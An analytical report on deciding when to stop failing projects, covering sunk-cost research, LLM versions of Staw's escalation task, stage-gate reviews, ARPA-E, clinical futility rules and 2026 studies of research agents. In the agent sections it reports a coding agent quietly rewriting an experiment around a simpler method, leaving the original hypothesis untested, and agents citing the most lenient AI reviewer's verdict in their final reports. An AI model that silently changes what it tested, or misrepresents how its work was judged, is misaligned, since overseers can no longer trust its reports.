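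The example depends on the list being finite. In the basic model of research, there is no such list to exhaust, and each failure makes the next experiment less attractive. A research agent working through a fixed grid of learning rates has a finite list, so the effort it has already put in is a reason to continue. For an agent that keeps inventing new variants of one idea, which is closer to the basic model, past effort is a warning.

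The argument from limited resources applies directly to agents. If an agent has spent $80 of a $100 budget and a rival approach needs $50 to produce anything, the agent can no longer switch, so its outside option has lost its value. The argument from reputation applies less. A company that often cancels projects may find it harder to recruit partners for the next one, but an agent running overnight has no partners to lose. If its owner still wants it to finish what it starts, the owner can include that preference in the value of finishing.

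None of these reasons explains all of the human evidence. In *Evaluating the Sunk Cost Effect*, Ronayne, Sgroi and Tuckwell (2020) had people earn a lottery by working on a task, then offered to exchange it for a clearly better one. The work carried no information about which lottery was better, and people were free to switch, but 23% kept the worse lottery. The endowment effect, the tendency to value something more because one owns it, accounted for only about a third of this. Some people do respond to past effort itself, although more than three-quarters of the people in this experiment did not.

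### What helps people stop

The best-known remedy is to have a different person make the second decision, because Staw found that students who inherited the first choice escalated less. However, Schulz-Hardt's finding implies that a newcomer who favours the project will continue it much as its founder would. Replacing the original decision-maker therefore helps mainly when that person favours the project and the replacement does not.

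Newcomers to a project can also be influenced by what other people have already put into it. Białek and colleagues describe a study by Olivola (2018) in which people were more willing to keep eating a bland cake if someone else had put time, effort and money into it. In 2022, Schultze and Schulz-Hardt tested whether a change of responsibility reduces escalation. FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, an entry in a public record of replications, classes the outcome as mixed.

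Evidence from working organisations is scarce. Barton, Duchon and Dunegan (1989), in *An empirical test of Staw and Ross's prescriptions*, tested recommended remedies for escalation bias on people from a single organisation. According to Armstrong and colleagues, Barton and colleagues found no such bias, perhaps because the decision was familiar. If there was no bias, the test could not show whether the remedies reduce it.

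Another proposal is to judge managers by how they make decisions instead of how the decisions turn out, so that a failed project threatens them less. Simonson and Staw (1992) compared this with other techniques. FORRT's *Deescalation strategies* records one 2021 attempt to replicate their study, which failed even though the researchers followed the original materials and procedure as closely as possible.

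Information about alternatives has better support, since Sleesman and colleagues linked it to less escalation in their meta-analysis. It also fits the theory of stopping, because it makes people think about the value of their outside option. An agent could be required to name the best other use of the next $100 before spending it. Some organisations instead set a kill criterion before a project begins, so that nobody has to judge the project after becoming attached to it.

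### Staw's task given to a language model

Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025), in *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, gave versions of Staw's task to o4-mini, an OpenAI model from April 2025. They ran 6,500 trials in four studies. The first, with 2,000 trials, followed Staw's design. In half of the trials, the model chose which division would receive the first $10 million, and the researchers then warned it in the prompt that its job depended on sound judgement. In the other half, it played a new executive who had inherited the choice.

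| Who divided the $20 million | Share for the originally funded division after bad results | Share after good results |
|---|---|---|
| Staw's students who had made the first choice | 65% | 46% |
| Armstrong and colleagues' students, average of seven comparisons | 54% | 55% |
| o4-mini, after making the first choice | 23% ($4.65 million) | 72% ($14.41 million) |
| o4-mini, after inheriting the first choice | 26% ($5.18 million) | 71% ($14.19 million) |

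The model thus moved money away from the failing division. It moved slightly more when it had made the original choice, which is the reverse of Staw's finding. Białek's participants also favoured the better division, but much less consistently. The news about results accounted for 1.6% of the variation in their allocations, compared with 89% for o4-mini. Part of that gap arises because the experiment with people compared hundreds of individuals, while the experiment with o4-mini repeated a few prompts to one model.

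The case does not contain enough information to work out the best allocation, as Armstrong and colleagues pointed out about Staw's students. We therefore cannot tell whether o4-mini's behaviour was rational, as Barkett and colleagues call it. The model may have judged the divisions' prospects well, or it may have followed the recent trend. An agent that followed the trend would avoid escalation in this task but might drop a promising approach after a few poor results. The model may also have recognised Staw's famous case from its training data, since the prompts kept the original divisions and dates (1967 and 1972).

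### Advisers, peers and personal motives

In the second study, o4-mini advised a vice-president who had made the first investment and now proposed either to reinvest in the same division or to invest in the other. Barkett and colleagues report that the model supported escalation in 26% of 2,000 cases, but that is hard to reconcile with the figures for the separate conditions.

| Results of the first investment | Vice-president's plan | "Support rate" |
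|---|---|---|
| Good | Reinvest in the same division | 5.6% |
| Good | Shift to the other division | 85.8% |
| Bad | Reinvest in the same division | 0% |
| Bad | Shift to the other division | 12.6% |

If the rate means support for the vice-president's plan, the model usually approved of leaving a successful division and usually opposed leaving a failing one. That would contradict the first study, and it would mean that in most of the 520 cases counted as support for escalation, the model supported a shift. If the rate instead means support for the original division, the second row makes sense, but the first does not, because the model would almost never have backed a successful division when the vice-president wanted to reinvest in it. Under either reading, the 0% in the third row fits a model that opposes escalation, but the overall figure of 26% has no clear meaning.

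In the third study, two copies of the model exchanged three rounds of messages before dividing the money, always after bad results. Barkett and colleagues report escalation in 46.2% of 249 trials when one copy was the vice-president and the other only an adviser, and in 99.2% of 251 trials when the two were peers who decided jointly. By contrast, in the first study, a single model with the same responsibility and the same bad news never gave the failing division more than $8 million in 500 trials.

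If the result is correct, it matters for research systems in which several agents discuss what to do next. Two agents could each add arguments for the current plan until neither questions it. But this study's figures conflict as well. The reported average shares for Consumer Products, 0.462 in the hierarchy and 0.992 among peers, are identical to the escalation rates. The reported average for all trials is 0.487, but two groups of nearly equal size with those averages would give about 0.73.

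Barkett and colleagues also write that each group would have had about 68 cases of escalation if hierarchy made no difference. Their own totals give about 182, and 68 is the expected number of trials without escalation. This may be only a slip in the text. But if they swapped the two labels in the data, the peers escalated in fewer than 1% of trials. The experiments and results are public, so other researchers can check. Until someone does, the 99.2% figure is weak evidence about how agents behave in groups.

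In the fourth study, the prompt gave the model a personal stake. The model played a finance executive who had championed one division for more than twenty years while its performance declined. The executive had stock options that depended on the division, an insecure job, a divorce and a child's college fees to pay. Across 2,000 trials, the model allocated an average of 68.95% of a $50 million budget to the failing division.

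This prompt gives the model reasons to escalate. An executive whose options depend on a division can gain personally from funding it, even if the company loses. Economists call this an agency problem, and Sleesman and colleagues list it among the causes of human escalation. The model may therefore have accurately played a self-interested character without itself tending to escalate. Barkett and colleagues compared the average with an even split, rather than with answers to a prompt without the personal details, so the study cannot show which detail mattered, or how much.

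The number of trials also makes the evidence look stronger than it is. The lower quartile of the allocations equals the median, at 64.61%, and the upper quartile equals the maximum, at 83.60%. So at least a quarter of the answers were exactly 64.61%, and about a quarter were exactly 83.60%. Repeating one prompt 2,000 times gives a precise estimate of how o4-mini responds to that prompt, but little evidence about other prompts or models.

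### Evidence from other models

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CogBias*, tested three other models, GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, for a wide range of biases. They gave each model two versions of each question, one with a detail that might trigger a bias and one without. Their 30,000 judgement questions cover the sunk-cost effect, anchoring (being influenced by an irrelevant number), neglect of base rates and a preference for the status quo. Across these questions, the triggers shifted the models' answers by between 2.7 and 7.7 percentage points on average.

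These averages do not show how much of the shift came from sunk costs, and the models are old by the standards of late 2026. Prompts intended to counteract judgement biases made the answers slightly worse, lowering accuracy by 4.4%, although similar prompts greatly reduced the models' tendency to pick the first option in a list. Warning an agent about sunk costs in its instructions may therefore not improve its stopping decisions.

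Huang and colleagues also tried activation steering, which changes a model's internal signals while it produces an answer. This cut the share of biased answers by 26–32%. But for judgement biases, it lowered Qwen's scores on other benchmarks by as much as 19 percentage points, a large loss for an agent that has to do research as well as decide when to stop.

### Does a vignette predict behaviour on a long run?

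An agent's response to a short hypothetical scenario is a poor guide to what it will do over a run of many hours. Such scenarios don't reliably predict even people's behavior. Białek and colleagues cite an experiment by Negrini, Riedl and Wibral (2020) in which the same participants showed a sunk-cost effect in hypothetical scenarios and the reverse effect when they made actual investment decisions.

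For a language model, Staw's task differs from research in ways that matter for deciding when to stop. The task presents the results in a short table, whereas a research agent has to produce its own and decide whether a failure reflects a bad idea, a weak test or a bug. The task also provides an alternative, the second division. A research agent often has to invent one, and until it does, it has nothing to compare its current approach with.

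The history also differs from that in the first study, where o4-mini had made one earlier choice. After a day of work, an agent may reread many pages of its own plans and arguments for the current approach. These could make continuing seem natural, or they could include a clear record of failures that makes quitting easier. Barkett and colleagues did not vary the length of the history or the timing of the feedback, so their results do not show which is more likely.

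Most importantly, the vignette presents the model with a new decision about how to divide $20 million. In a long run, the agent has to notice for itself that there is a decision to make, unless the harness schedules a review. A model that would abandon a failing division when asked may still run the next experiment simply because its instructions say to.

An agent can persist with a failing project even when it has no memory of its earlier investment, as Smith's compression agent did when it kept extending the code it was given. A vignette about sunk costs would not detect this, and making the model less sensitive to past investment would not prevent it.

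## How do R&D organisations decide which projects to end?

A weak project in a company or public agency can continue because nothing prompts anyone to review it, as can happen in an unattended agent's loop. Many organisations therefore schedule decisions on whether to continue. One well-known method is stage-gate review, which Robert Cooper, a specialist in product development, devised in the 1980s.

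### Gates and kill criteria

Cooper's *The Stage‐Gate Idea to Launch System* divides a project into stages, typically five, with a gate before each. At a gate, managers decide whether to pay for the next stage. KTN's *Stage-Gate*, a short guide to the method, lists three possible outcomes: the project gets more money, goes back for further work, or ends. According to the company Stage-Gate, these managers, called gatekeepers, come from several departments and compare the team's results with defined criteria.

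In many companies that Cooper investigated, gate meetings turned into progress reports because managers had no intention of ending a project once it was under way. Many companies also continue any project that is on schedule and within budget, although a project can still be both after its market has disappeared. Royer's *Why Bad Projects Are So Hard to Kill* describes how the electronics company RCA kept funding its SelectaVision videodisc player after every competitor had abandoned videodisc research.

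A kill criterion is usable if it specifies a condition that someone can measure, a date for measuring it, and a person outside the project who will act on the result. Without a measurable condition, the team can argue that almost any result is promising. Without a date, it can always say that the result has not arrived yet. The decision needs an outsider because the person who owns the project has the most to lose from ending it, in addition to the psychological reasons to continue.

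KTN's example of a criterion is a projected market growth rate of at least 6%. That is measurable, but it depends on a forecast, which an optimistic team can adjust until it passes, whereas a result that already exists is harder to adjust. A research agent might set a spending limit in place of the date and end work on a new optimiser if, after $200 of experiments, it has not beaten the old one by 1% on average over five random starting points.

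Some reasons to stop arise between gates. Cooper recommends a list of "red flags", such as a technical obstacle or a large fall in expected sales, that require the project leader to call an immediate review. The reason may also lie outside the project. *5 tips for making smart decisions on research projects*, by the drug company Novartis, describes a project that the company ended as soon as it became clear that competitors were too far ahead.

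Cooper also proposes comparing projects by a Productivity Index, which divides a project's estimated value by the money or working days still needed to finish it and leaves out sunk costs. In one of his examples, a company has 16 major projects that need 60.7 full-time staff, but only 26 staff are available. Its managers rank the projects by this index and a scorecard, fund the top six and put the other ten on hold.

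The index has a weakness near the end of a project. If the value stays the same while the remaining work falls from 50 days to 10, the index rises fivefold. That is correct if only 10 days really remain. But a team that always believes it is 10 days from finishing will always compute a high index, and so will an agent that always expects the next experiment to work.

Cooper cites an estimate that only one in four projects entering full development succeeds commercially, and he treats the other three as wrong decisions. But a project can be a good bet and still fail. To judge whether gates work, we need to know the payoffs and what the rejected projects would have achieved, as well as the share of failures.

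### AstraZeneca's success rate

The drug industry has better records than most, because regulators require companies to test drugs in fixed phases. *Lessons learned from the fate of AstraZeneca's drug pipeline* (2014) reviewed the company's small-molecule projects from 2005 to 2010 and grouped the causes of success and failure under five "R"s: the right target, tissue, safety, patient and commercial potential. A sixth factor was the right culture, in which staff try to find out whether a drug works instead of just moving it to the next phase.

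In 2011, AstraZeneca began to revise its research strategy around the five Rs. By its own count, the share of candidate drugs that got from nomination through phase III, the last large trials before approval, rose from 4% in 2005–2010 to 19% in 2012–2016.

This is a large improvement, but it is weak evidence about stopping. If AstraZeneca had only ended doomed candidates sooner after nomination, it would have saved money but the success rate would not have changed, because a candidate counts as a failure whether it fails in phase I or phase III. To raise the rate, the company had to nominate better candidates or fewer poor ones. For example, if it had nominated 21 candidates instead of 100 and got the same four successes, the rate would have risen from 4% to 19%.

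The comparison has other problems. AstraZeneca changed its methods of choosing targets, modelling doses and testing safety at the same time as its decision-making, so the rate does not show how much each change contributed. There was no comparison group. The starting point was unusually low, so some recovery was likely under any strategy. BioCentury's *R is for readout* (2018) notes that in the earlier period the company brought more compounds than average into late development, where they failed at a higher rate than average. It adds that the later data cover well-established targets and conventional types of drug, and that novel biology would be a more telling test. A drug usually takes more than five years to go from nomination to the end of phase III, so the figure for 2012–2016 presumably combines different drugs at different phases.

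### Why failing drug projects are hard to end

Drug companies can save money by deciding earlier whether to end a project. *Why is it hard to terminate failing projects in pharmaceutical R&D?* (Peck, Lendrem and colleagues, 2015) discusses this "quick-kill" approach and the obstacles to it. One obstacle is a target for the number of projects that advance. In The Medicine Maker's *Accepting R&D Failure*, Dennis Lendrem, one of Peck's co-authors, recalls a 1990 meeting about whether to apply for permission to test a drug in people. The company had a yearly quota of applications to meet, and the existing data on the drug were poor. Some colleagues opposed another toxicity test because it would delay the application and might produce more bad news.

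Under the theory of stopping, a test is worth running only if some result would change the decision, so the possibility of bad news is a reason to run it. But a manager judged on meeting the quota gains nothing from a result that ends the project.

Lendrem also blames the industry's drive for speed between 1990 and 2010. Companies ran development tasks in parallel instead of one after another, which halved development time for successful drugs. But most drugs fail, and by the time an early task failed, the company had already paid for the later ones. A research agent that launches ten experiments at once makes the same tradeoff. It gets an answer sooner, but if the first experiment shows that the idea is wrong, it has already spent resources on the other nine.

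Peck and colleagues recommend calculating what a continuing project prevents the organisation from doing, and presenting its termination as a gain for the work it was preventing. They also recommend telling staff how their early decisions turned out, so that staff can learn from their mistakes. This is hard to do for terminations, because a project that has ended produces no further results.

Killing projects quickly also loses some good ones, because early tests are sometimes wrong. Suppose 10 of 100 drug candidates would work, and full development costs 10 units for each candidate. An early test costs 1 unit per candidate and rejects 80% of the bad candidates, but also 20% of the good ones. Developing all 100 costs 1,000 units and yields ten drugs, while testing first costs 360 and yields eight. If more candidates are available, the company can spend the remaining 640 units testing and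 developing them, for a total of about 22 drugs. If no more are available, testing saves 640 units but loses two drugs, which is a bad trade if each drug is worth more than 320 units.

### How ARPA-E changes and ends projects

ARPA-E, a US agency that funds high-risk energy research, manages its projects more actively than most public funders. Its program directors meet each funded team every quarter and can change the project's milestones, budget or length, or recommend ending it. The National Academies' *ARPA-E’s Internal Operations*, part of a 2017 assessment, found that the agency had ended 25 of 440 completed projects early, or about 6%. But at least 45% of projects had a milestone added or removed, and on average a project's budget grew by $0.2 million and its length by half a year.

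Each quarter, the directors rate projects green if they are on track, yellow if they have missed milestones but can recover, and red if they have missed major milestones and may not recover. The National Academies report how likely a project is to move from one rating to another in the next quarter.

| Rating this quarter | Red next quarter | Yellow next quarter | Green next quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
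| Red | 66% | 29% | 5% |
| Yellow | 8% | 71% | 21% |
| Green | 1% | 21% | 78% |

Of the 25 terminated projects, 22 were rated red when they ended, but some other projects had several red quarters in a row, recovered and ran to full term. If the agency had automatically ended every project after two red quarters, about a third of those projects would otherwise have had a better rating in the following quarter, assuming that a project is as likely to improve after a second red quarter as after a first.

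That figure probably overstates the harm of such a rule. The table has no column for termination, so it seems to cover only projects that the directors chose to continue, which were presumably the more promising ones. A rating can also improve without any research success, because the director who assigns it can lower the milestones. The records do not show how often a project recovered because its target had become easier.

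Goldstein and Kearney (2020), in *Know when to fold ‘em*, analysed the agency's internal data in more detail. Directors changed projects more in response to poor performance than to strong performance. Projects whose budget or timeline they had cut were less likely to produce short-term research outputs than uncut projects that ended up at a similar size. This fits the view that directors recognised the weaker projects, but the cuts themselves may have disrupted the work, and nobody knows what the 25 terminated projects would have produced.

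*Funding Breakthrough Research* (Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues, 2018) reports from the same data that the directors expanded more projects than they cut. This is not necessarily a sign of escalation, since more money may be well spent on a team that has already solved the hard part of a problem.

The data also allow a rough check on whether a new decision-maker ends more projects. The program director changed at least once in 70% of the projects, usually because the director's fixed term had ended. The National Academies found no relationship between a change of director and early termination, after controlling for the type of organisation and the initial size and length of the award. With only 25 terminations, however, the analysis could easily have missed a moderate effect.

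### Conditional power in clinical trials

Clinical trials have the most exact stopping rules. A trial is futile if it is unlikely to achieve its purpose even if it runs to the end. *Futility Monitoring in Clinical Trials* (Ortega‐Villa, Grieco and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes whether a null result is likely from whether it would still be informative, two questions that are easy to confuse.

The answer to the second question differed between two trials. The researchers running ACTIV-4B, a trial of blood-clot prevention in COVID-19 outpatients, expected 4–8% of untreated patients to suffer a serious event. Only five of the first 558 patients did, so the trial could not have shown whether the treatment worked, and it ended early. By contrast, a trial of the HIV vaccine AIDSVAX in more than 5,000 people found an efficacy of only 6%, which reliably showed that the vaccine did not work. An agent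 should consider a redesign in the first situation and can report a negative result in the second.

Conditional power answers the first question. It is the probability that the final result will be statistically significant, given the data so far and an assumption about the rest. A trial's Z-score is the estimated effect of the treatment divided by its standard error, and a final score above 1.96 counts as significant. After a fraction t of the planned data, the results so far contribute B = Z√t to the final score. The remaining data will add a random amount with mean θ(1 − t) and variance 1 − t, where θ is the average final score for a treatment of the assumed strength. Conditional power is therefore:

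CP = Φ((B + θ(1 − t) − 1.96) / √(1 − t))

Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x.

Suppose that halfway through a trial Z is 0.5, so B is 0.354. The planners gave the trial a 90% chance (its power) of detecting the effect they expected, which corresponds to a θ of 3.24. If the current trend continues instead, θ is B/t, or 0.707.

| Assumption about the second half | Expected final Z | Chance of a significant result |
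|---|---|---|
| The treatment has no effect | 0.35 | 1% |
| The current trend continues | 0.71 | 4% |
| The treatment has the effect the planners expected | 1.97 | 51% |

A common rule is to stop a trial if its conditional power falls below a threshold, usually 20% or less. On the same data, this trial would stop if conditional power were calculated assuming the current trend, but continue if it were calculated assuming the planned effect.

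Assuming the current trend will continue means treating a noisy estimate as exact, while assuming the planned effect means ignoring the results from the first half of the trial. One way to combine them is to estimate how likely the planned effect was before the trial, then update that probability using the halfway result. If the treatment has either the planned effect or none, a Z-score of 0.5 at the halfway point is about 4.4 times as likely with no effect as with the planned one. A researcher who initially gave the planned effect a 50% probability should now give it 19%, which implies a 10% chance of final significance. One who began at 80% should now give it 48%, which implies a 25% chance. If the trial continues only when the chance of significance is at least 20%, the first researcher should stop and the second should continue, because they had different evidence before the trial.

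Ortega-Villa and colleagues recommend assuming the planned effect in the main conditional power calculation, because results under the current trend vary so much. *A retrospective analysis of conditional power assumptions in clinical trials* found that when a treatment did little or nothing, assuming the current trend could identify futility after only 20–30% of the trial. But when the treatment worked as planned, conditional power fluctuated widely under the current trend and stayed high under the planned effect.

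Repeated checks make this worse. A trial with 90% power that checks at six evenly spaced points, using a 20% threshold and the current trend, will miss a real effect 31% of the time instead of 10%. If it uses the planned effect rather than the current trend, it will miss a real effect at most 12.5% of the time, however often it checks.

Another measure, reverse conditional power, requires no assumption about the effect. It is the share of trials with barely significant final results that had results this poor or worse at the same point. In the example, it is about 10%. Ortega-Villa and colleagues suggest stopping when it falls to 2.5%, so the trial would continue. With six checks, that rule misses a real effect 11% of the time.

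### A trial that stopped too soon

LUME-Lung 2 tested nintedanib in patients with lung cancer. The trial's guideline was to consider stopping if conditional power under the current trend fell below 20%. Just before the halfway point it was 10%, and in March 2011 the monitoring board recommended ending enrolment. The investigators analysed the data the following year and found that the drug had significantly delayed progression of the disease (hazard ratio 0.83, p = 0.0435). Ortega-Villa and colleagues calculate that conditional power under the planned effect was 62% when the board made its recommendation.

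Another problem was that the board's check used the treating doctors' judgement of whether the cancer had progressed, while the final analysis used a central review. In a later reanalysis at seven points in the trial, conditional power based on the doctors' assessments fell below 20% only around the time of the actual check. The final result was only just significant, so the case is clearer evidence of a mistaken forecast than of the loss of a valuable drug.

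Such errors usually stay hidden once a project has ended. This one was found because the investigators still analysed the results from patients already in the trial.

Most futility decisions in medicine are probably sound. *A systematic survey of randomised trials that stopped early* (Walter, Han and colleagues, 2020) examined 52 trials that had stopped for futility. Conditional power was usually low where it could be calculated, though in a few trials it was fairly high under the planned effect. However, 58% of the trials had no stopping rule specified in advance, and only five mentioned conditional power as a criterion.

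Walter and colleagues also point out that a trial stopped for futility tends to underestimate the treatment's effect, because the rule selects trials with unluckily poor results. An agent's notes on the approaches it has dropped will have the same bias, so those approaches will look worse than they are if the agent later compares them with ones it tested in full.

### When strict stopping discourages original work

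Stopping rules can also influence what researchers attempt. The National Academies summarise an argument by the economist Gustavo Manso (2011) that short-term rewards and strict termination suit incremental work, while exploratory work requires tolerance for early failure and a long time horizon.

A simplified example shows why. A researcher has two periods and a familiar method that succeeds half the time in each. A new method has a 35% chance of being workable, in which case it succeeds in both periods; otherwise it always fails. If the researcher may continue after a failure, the familiar method yields 1 success on average. Trying the new method first yields 1.025, because the researcher can return to the familiar one if it fails. If funding ends after a failure in the first period, the familiar method averages 0.75 successes and the new one 0.70, so the strict rule discourages the researcher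 from trying the new method.

Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2011) compared scientists funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, which lets them choose and change their research directions, with similarly qualified scientists whose grants from the US National Institutes of Health had predefined aims. They reported that the Hughes scientists published more high-impact papers. Because the institute chose whom to fund, part of this result may reflect differences between the scientists that the comparison did not capture.

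The finding is also compatible with ending projects quickly. A Hughes scientist can drop a failing project without losing funding, whereas a scientist with a predefined aim has a reason to continue. So the evidence supports tolerance towards the researcher more than patience with each project. Azoulay and colleagues make a related point about ARPA-E, whose program directors tolerate failure when choosing projects but may later end them.

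### What carries over to a fast research agent

A written condition with a deadline is as useful to an agent as to a company, and much easier for the agent to apply. A gate meeting takes the time of several senior people, which is one reason companies hold few of them. An agent needs only some tokens to review its project, and its experiments may take only minutes, so it could hold a review after every experiment.

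Frequent reviews are risky if each one can end the project based on the latest trend. For example, an agent might compare two training methods over a hundred equal batches of data, with 90% power overall, and stop whenever conditional power under the current trend falls below 20%. Even if the new method is as good as the plan assumed, there is a 42% chance that the agent will drop it after the first batch. The agent would do better to set a few review points in advance or to calculate conditional power from the smallest improvement worth having.

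Conditional power applies only when the agent repeats the same comparison, for example from different random starting points. A clinical trial tests one fixed treatment, but an agent usually changes its method after each experiment. Its scores then do not reflect a single underlying effect, so projecting their trend to the end of the budget has no clear meaning. The agent instead needs an estimate of whether its next change will succeed, which clinical statistics do not provide.

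An agent can also recover more easily from a mistaken stop. Researchers cannot easily recall patients after ending a trial, and a company that ends a project may lose the team, but an agent can resume from its saved files. If it also has other ideas ready to test, it can use rough tests that reject some good ones, like the drug company with plenty of candidates.

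## Do today's research agents quit too late or too early?

Today's research agents do both, often in the same run. In experiments from 2026, agents tended to reject ideas too early, based on weak tests, and then stay too long with the approach that remained. It is harder to tell whether they end whole projects at the wrong time, because most of these experiments gave them no way to quit.

### Two unpublished papers and six days

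Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) introduced a method they call shadow evaluation in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They give an agent the central question of a research paper that is not yet public, and that paper's authors review the agent's answer as they would a conference submission. The agent cannot look up the findings, and the reviewers have already spent months on the question.

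They used two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026, a leading machine-learning conference. One was about whether a language model's persona can be broken down into traits and controlled by changing the model's weights. The other was about TabPFN and similar models, which make predictions from tables of data. For that paper, the agent had to design an alarm that goes off when new data make such a model less accurate, but not when the data have changed harmlessly. The alarm also had to use something specific to these models.

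Both main runs used Claude Opus 4.8 in an open-source harness called OpenClaw. Each agent had $3,000 of model credit, additional credit for GPUs, web access, and six days, including a one-day extension. It could start subagents and check its remaining time and money at any moment.

The reviewers gave the persona paper 2 out of 6 and the TabPFN paper 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents coped with the engineering, running hundreds of experiments and repairing rented machines that kept crashing. Nine of the eleven colleagues who made a prediction beforehand had expected them to get stuck in a loop of errors. The reviewers also found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and close to their own early ideas, but problems began when the agents tested those hypotheses.

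### Six approaches in fourteen hours

The TabPFN agent considered six approaches and rejected all of them within fourteen hours. It had about 110 hours left before the original deadline, but it never revised its approach again. Instead, it wrote a paper arguing that no detector of the requested kind could exist.

The persona agent planned to spend 36 to 48 hours comparing three methods. After a quick test of the first gave some positive results, it ignored the other two and stopped exploring after five hours. It also aimed to show that training a trait into a model would affect behaviour outside the training, but dropped that claim after an early test found no effect.

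Kirgis and colleagues had tried to prevent this after seeing agents commit too soon in pilot runs. They barred the agents from writing the paper for the first 48 hours unless a subagent judged the exploration sufficient, but the rule did not help. The agents started with their most ambitious hypothesis and moved down the list, so each hasty rejection left them with a less interesting one.

A weak test should barely change belief in an idea, and several weak tests of different ideas provide less evidence than they seem to. Suppose each of six independent approaches has a 30% chance of being workable, and a quick test detects a workable approach only 20% of the time. Before any tests, the chance that at least one approach works is 88%. After each approach has failed one test, it is still 83%.

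The reviews suggest that the two agents made somewhat different mistakes. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the TabPFN paper, wrote that in his experience the internal signals the agent tried do fail, so the agent was probably right to drop them. Its mistake was to conclude from a few failures that no signal could work, which Nguyen called a "proof by example" fallacy.

The persona agent's test was poor. Its reviewer, David Africa, thought the agent failed to produce the behaviour it was looking for largely because its training sets were small and either handwritten or generated by a model. Instead of redesigning the test, as it needed to, the agent used its compute to repeat the negative result on models of 3 to 14 billion parameters and on a second model family. This made the result look more solid but didn't fix the training data.

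### Staying with the paper that was left

Each agent could send its drafts to a subagent that saw only the finished paper and a review form. This reviewer never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision, and it raised many of the objections that the human reviewers made later. For example, it pointed out that the failure of six hand-designed measures did not show that TabPFN's internals offered no advantage.

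The agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats. They also gave too much weight to the most lenient of three outside AI reviewing tools. That tool had recommended accepting early drafts, and the agents cited its verdict in their final reports.

The internal reviews were too mild, mostly giving a "weak reject" to papers that the experts rejected outright. A harsher verdict might have led to a new start instead of another revision. Both papers were bad, so we can't tell from this experiment whether the AI reviewer could have recognised a good one.

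Both agents finished with more than half of their model credit unspent. The persona agent used just over a third, and the TabPFN agent used about 40%, leaving nearly $1,800. One of them declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after another rejection.

Kirgis and colleagues count the unused budgets as a failure. Under the theory of stopping, an agent should leave money unspent if it would only buy another round of caveats, but these agents could have spent it on a new approach. They could start subagents with no record of the earlier failures, yet they rarely used them to begin again, though they routinely used subagents for other work. They therefore stayed with one approach too long and ended the project too early.

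The agents did notice unfavorable results. When a test of a rival method contradicted the persona paper's main claim, the agent accepted the result. It also spent nine hours on three GPUs testing a new method, which failed. This was the closest either agent came to a late change of direction, and it happened only after people had given the agent an extra day.

### The design, the harness and the model

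The experiment's design may be partly to blame. Agents had to write a paper, with no option to abstain, so they could not simply report that six measures had failed and the question remained open. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that this may have led the TabPFN agent to write its negative paper. The requirement does not explain why the agent stopped looking for other approaches on the first day.

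A bug in the harness also forced Kirgis and colleagues to reset the agent's conversation 14 times in the TabPFN run and five times in the persona run. They doubt that this mattered much, because both runs failed in the same ways despite the different number of resets. Two runs are thin evidence, though. An agent that loses its history but keeps its draft has a strong cue to continue the draft, as Smith's compression agent did with its code.

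To check whether the results depended on OpenClaw or Opus 4.8, Kirgis and colleagues gave the TabPFN question to GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex harness. This time, whenever the agent stopped with budget left, the harness sent it back to work with a new review. The agent spent its $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours remaining. It moved between hypotheses for most of that time and began a larger test of one only after most of the credit was gone.

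GPT-5.6 Sol also ended with a negative finding based on underpowered experiments, although it found a dataset with real changes in the data, whereas Opus 4.8 had relied almost entirely on artificial changes. GPT-5.6 Sol had the opposite budget problem from Opus 4.8, but its tests were also too weak to show which hypothesis deserved more money.

The paper's coauthors disagree about the cause. The text attributes the failures to a lack of creative problem-solving, since the agents proposed good ideas at the start but could not repair or replace them later. Some coauthors prefer "epistemic lock-in", in which an early conclusion becomes hard to revise, and others see failures of reasoning and logic. The coauthors also list myopia and functional fixedness, the inability to see a new use for something familiar.

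Two research questions are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers. Some members of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself into superintelligence, and they disclose this as a possible bias. The team plans further runs with newer models, including Opus 5 and Fable 5, but Anthropic has deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research.

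### Single experiments

Agents have ended single experiments both too early and too late because they misread the state of a running job. In *ResearchGym*, Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) took five conference papers from 2025, removed the new method from each paper's code, and asked agents to beat the older methods that remained. Their main agent used GPT-5, with $10 of model credit and 12 hours per run. It succeeded in one of 15 runs.

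In an additional test, the agent could run several jobs in parallel. It started three training jobs, took their empty logs as a sign of failure, cancelled all three after 52 minutes, and scored zero. In another run on the same task, a job stalled and its log kept showing the same line. The agent kept checking the log for more than 55 messages, over at least ten minutes, without noticing the stall.

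An unchanging log therefore led the agent to abort in one run, possibly wrongly, and to wait pointlessly in the other. In both cases, the agent needed to know whether the process was still doing any work. A harness can often check this, whereas better judgement about research would not have helped.

Agents can also mistake slowness for failure. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) describes four attempts to produce a paper with agents. The agents were based on Gemini 2.5 Pro, while Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 wrote and ran the experiments. Three attempts failed, including one meant to combine a world model (a learned simulation of an environment) with a method that plans by searching through possible actions. When training hit time limits after 1% of its steps, the coding agent rewrote the program around a simpler and more familiar method.

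The rewrite effectively switched hypotheses, although nobody had decided to abandon the original one. Switching openly at least leaves a record that the original hypothesis remains untested. Without that record, a later reader may take the results as evidence about an idea the experiment no longer tested.

These models are old, and Opus 4.8's handling of crashing machines suggests that newer ones manage jobs better. Bugs in an agent's own code are a more lasting problem, because the experiment still finishes and returns a bad but believable score.

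### Approaches

*Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, published by the AI company Prime Intellect in August 2026, provides the broadest comparison, with 153 runs by 18 models. The agents had to train a small language model to a fixed prediction error, or loss, in as few steps as possible. They could change the optimiser and related settings but had no internet access. Their starting recipe needed 3,290 steps, and the human record was 2,600.

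Weaker models often dropped a whole family of ideas after a single training run. They treated their own crashes as evidence against an idea, and discarded small gains that did not set a record on their own. Grok 4.5 twice abandoned row normalisation because of scaling bugs in its own code.

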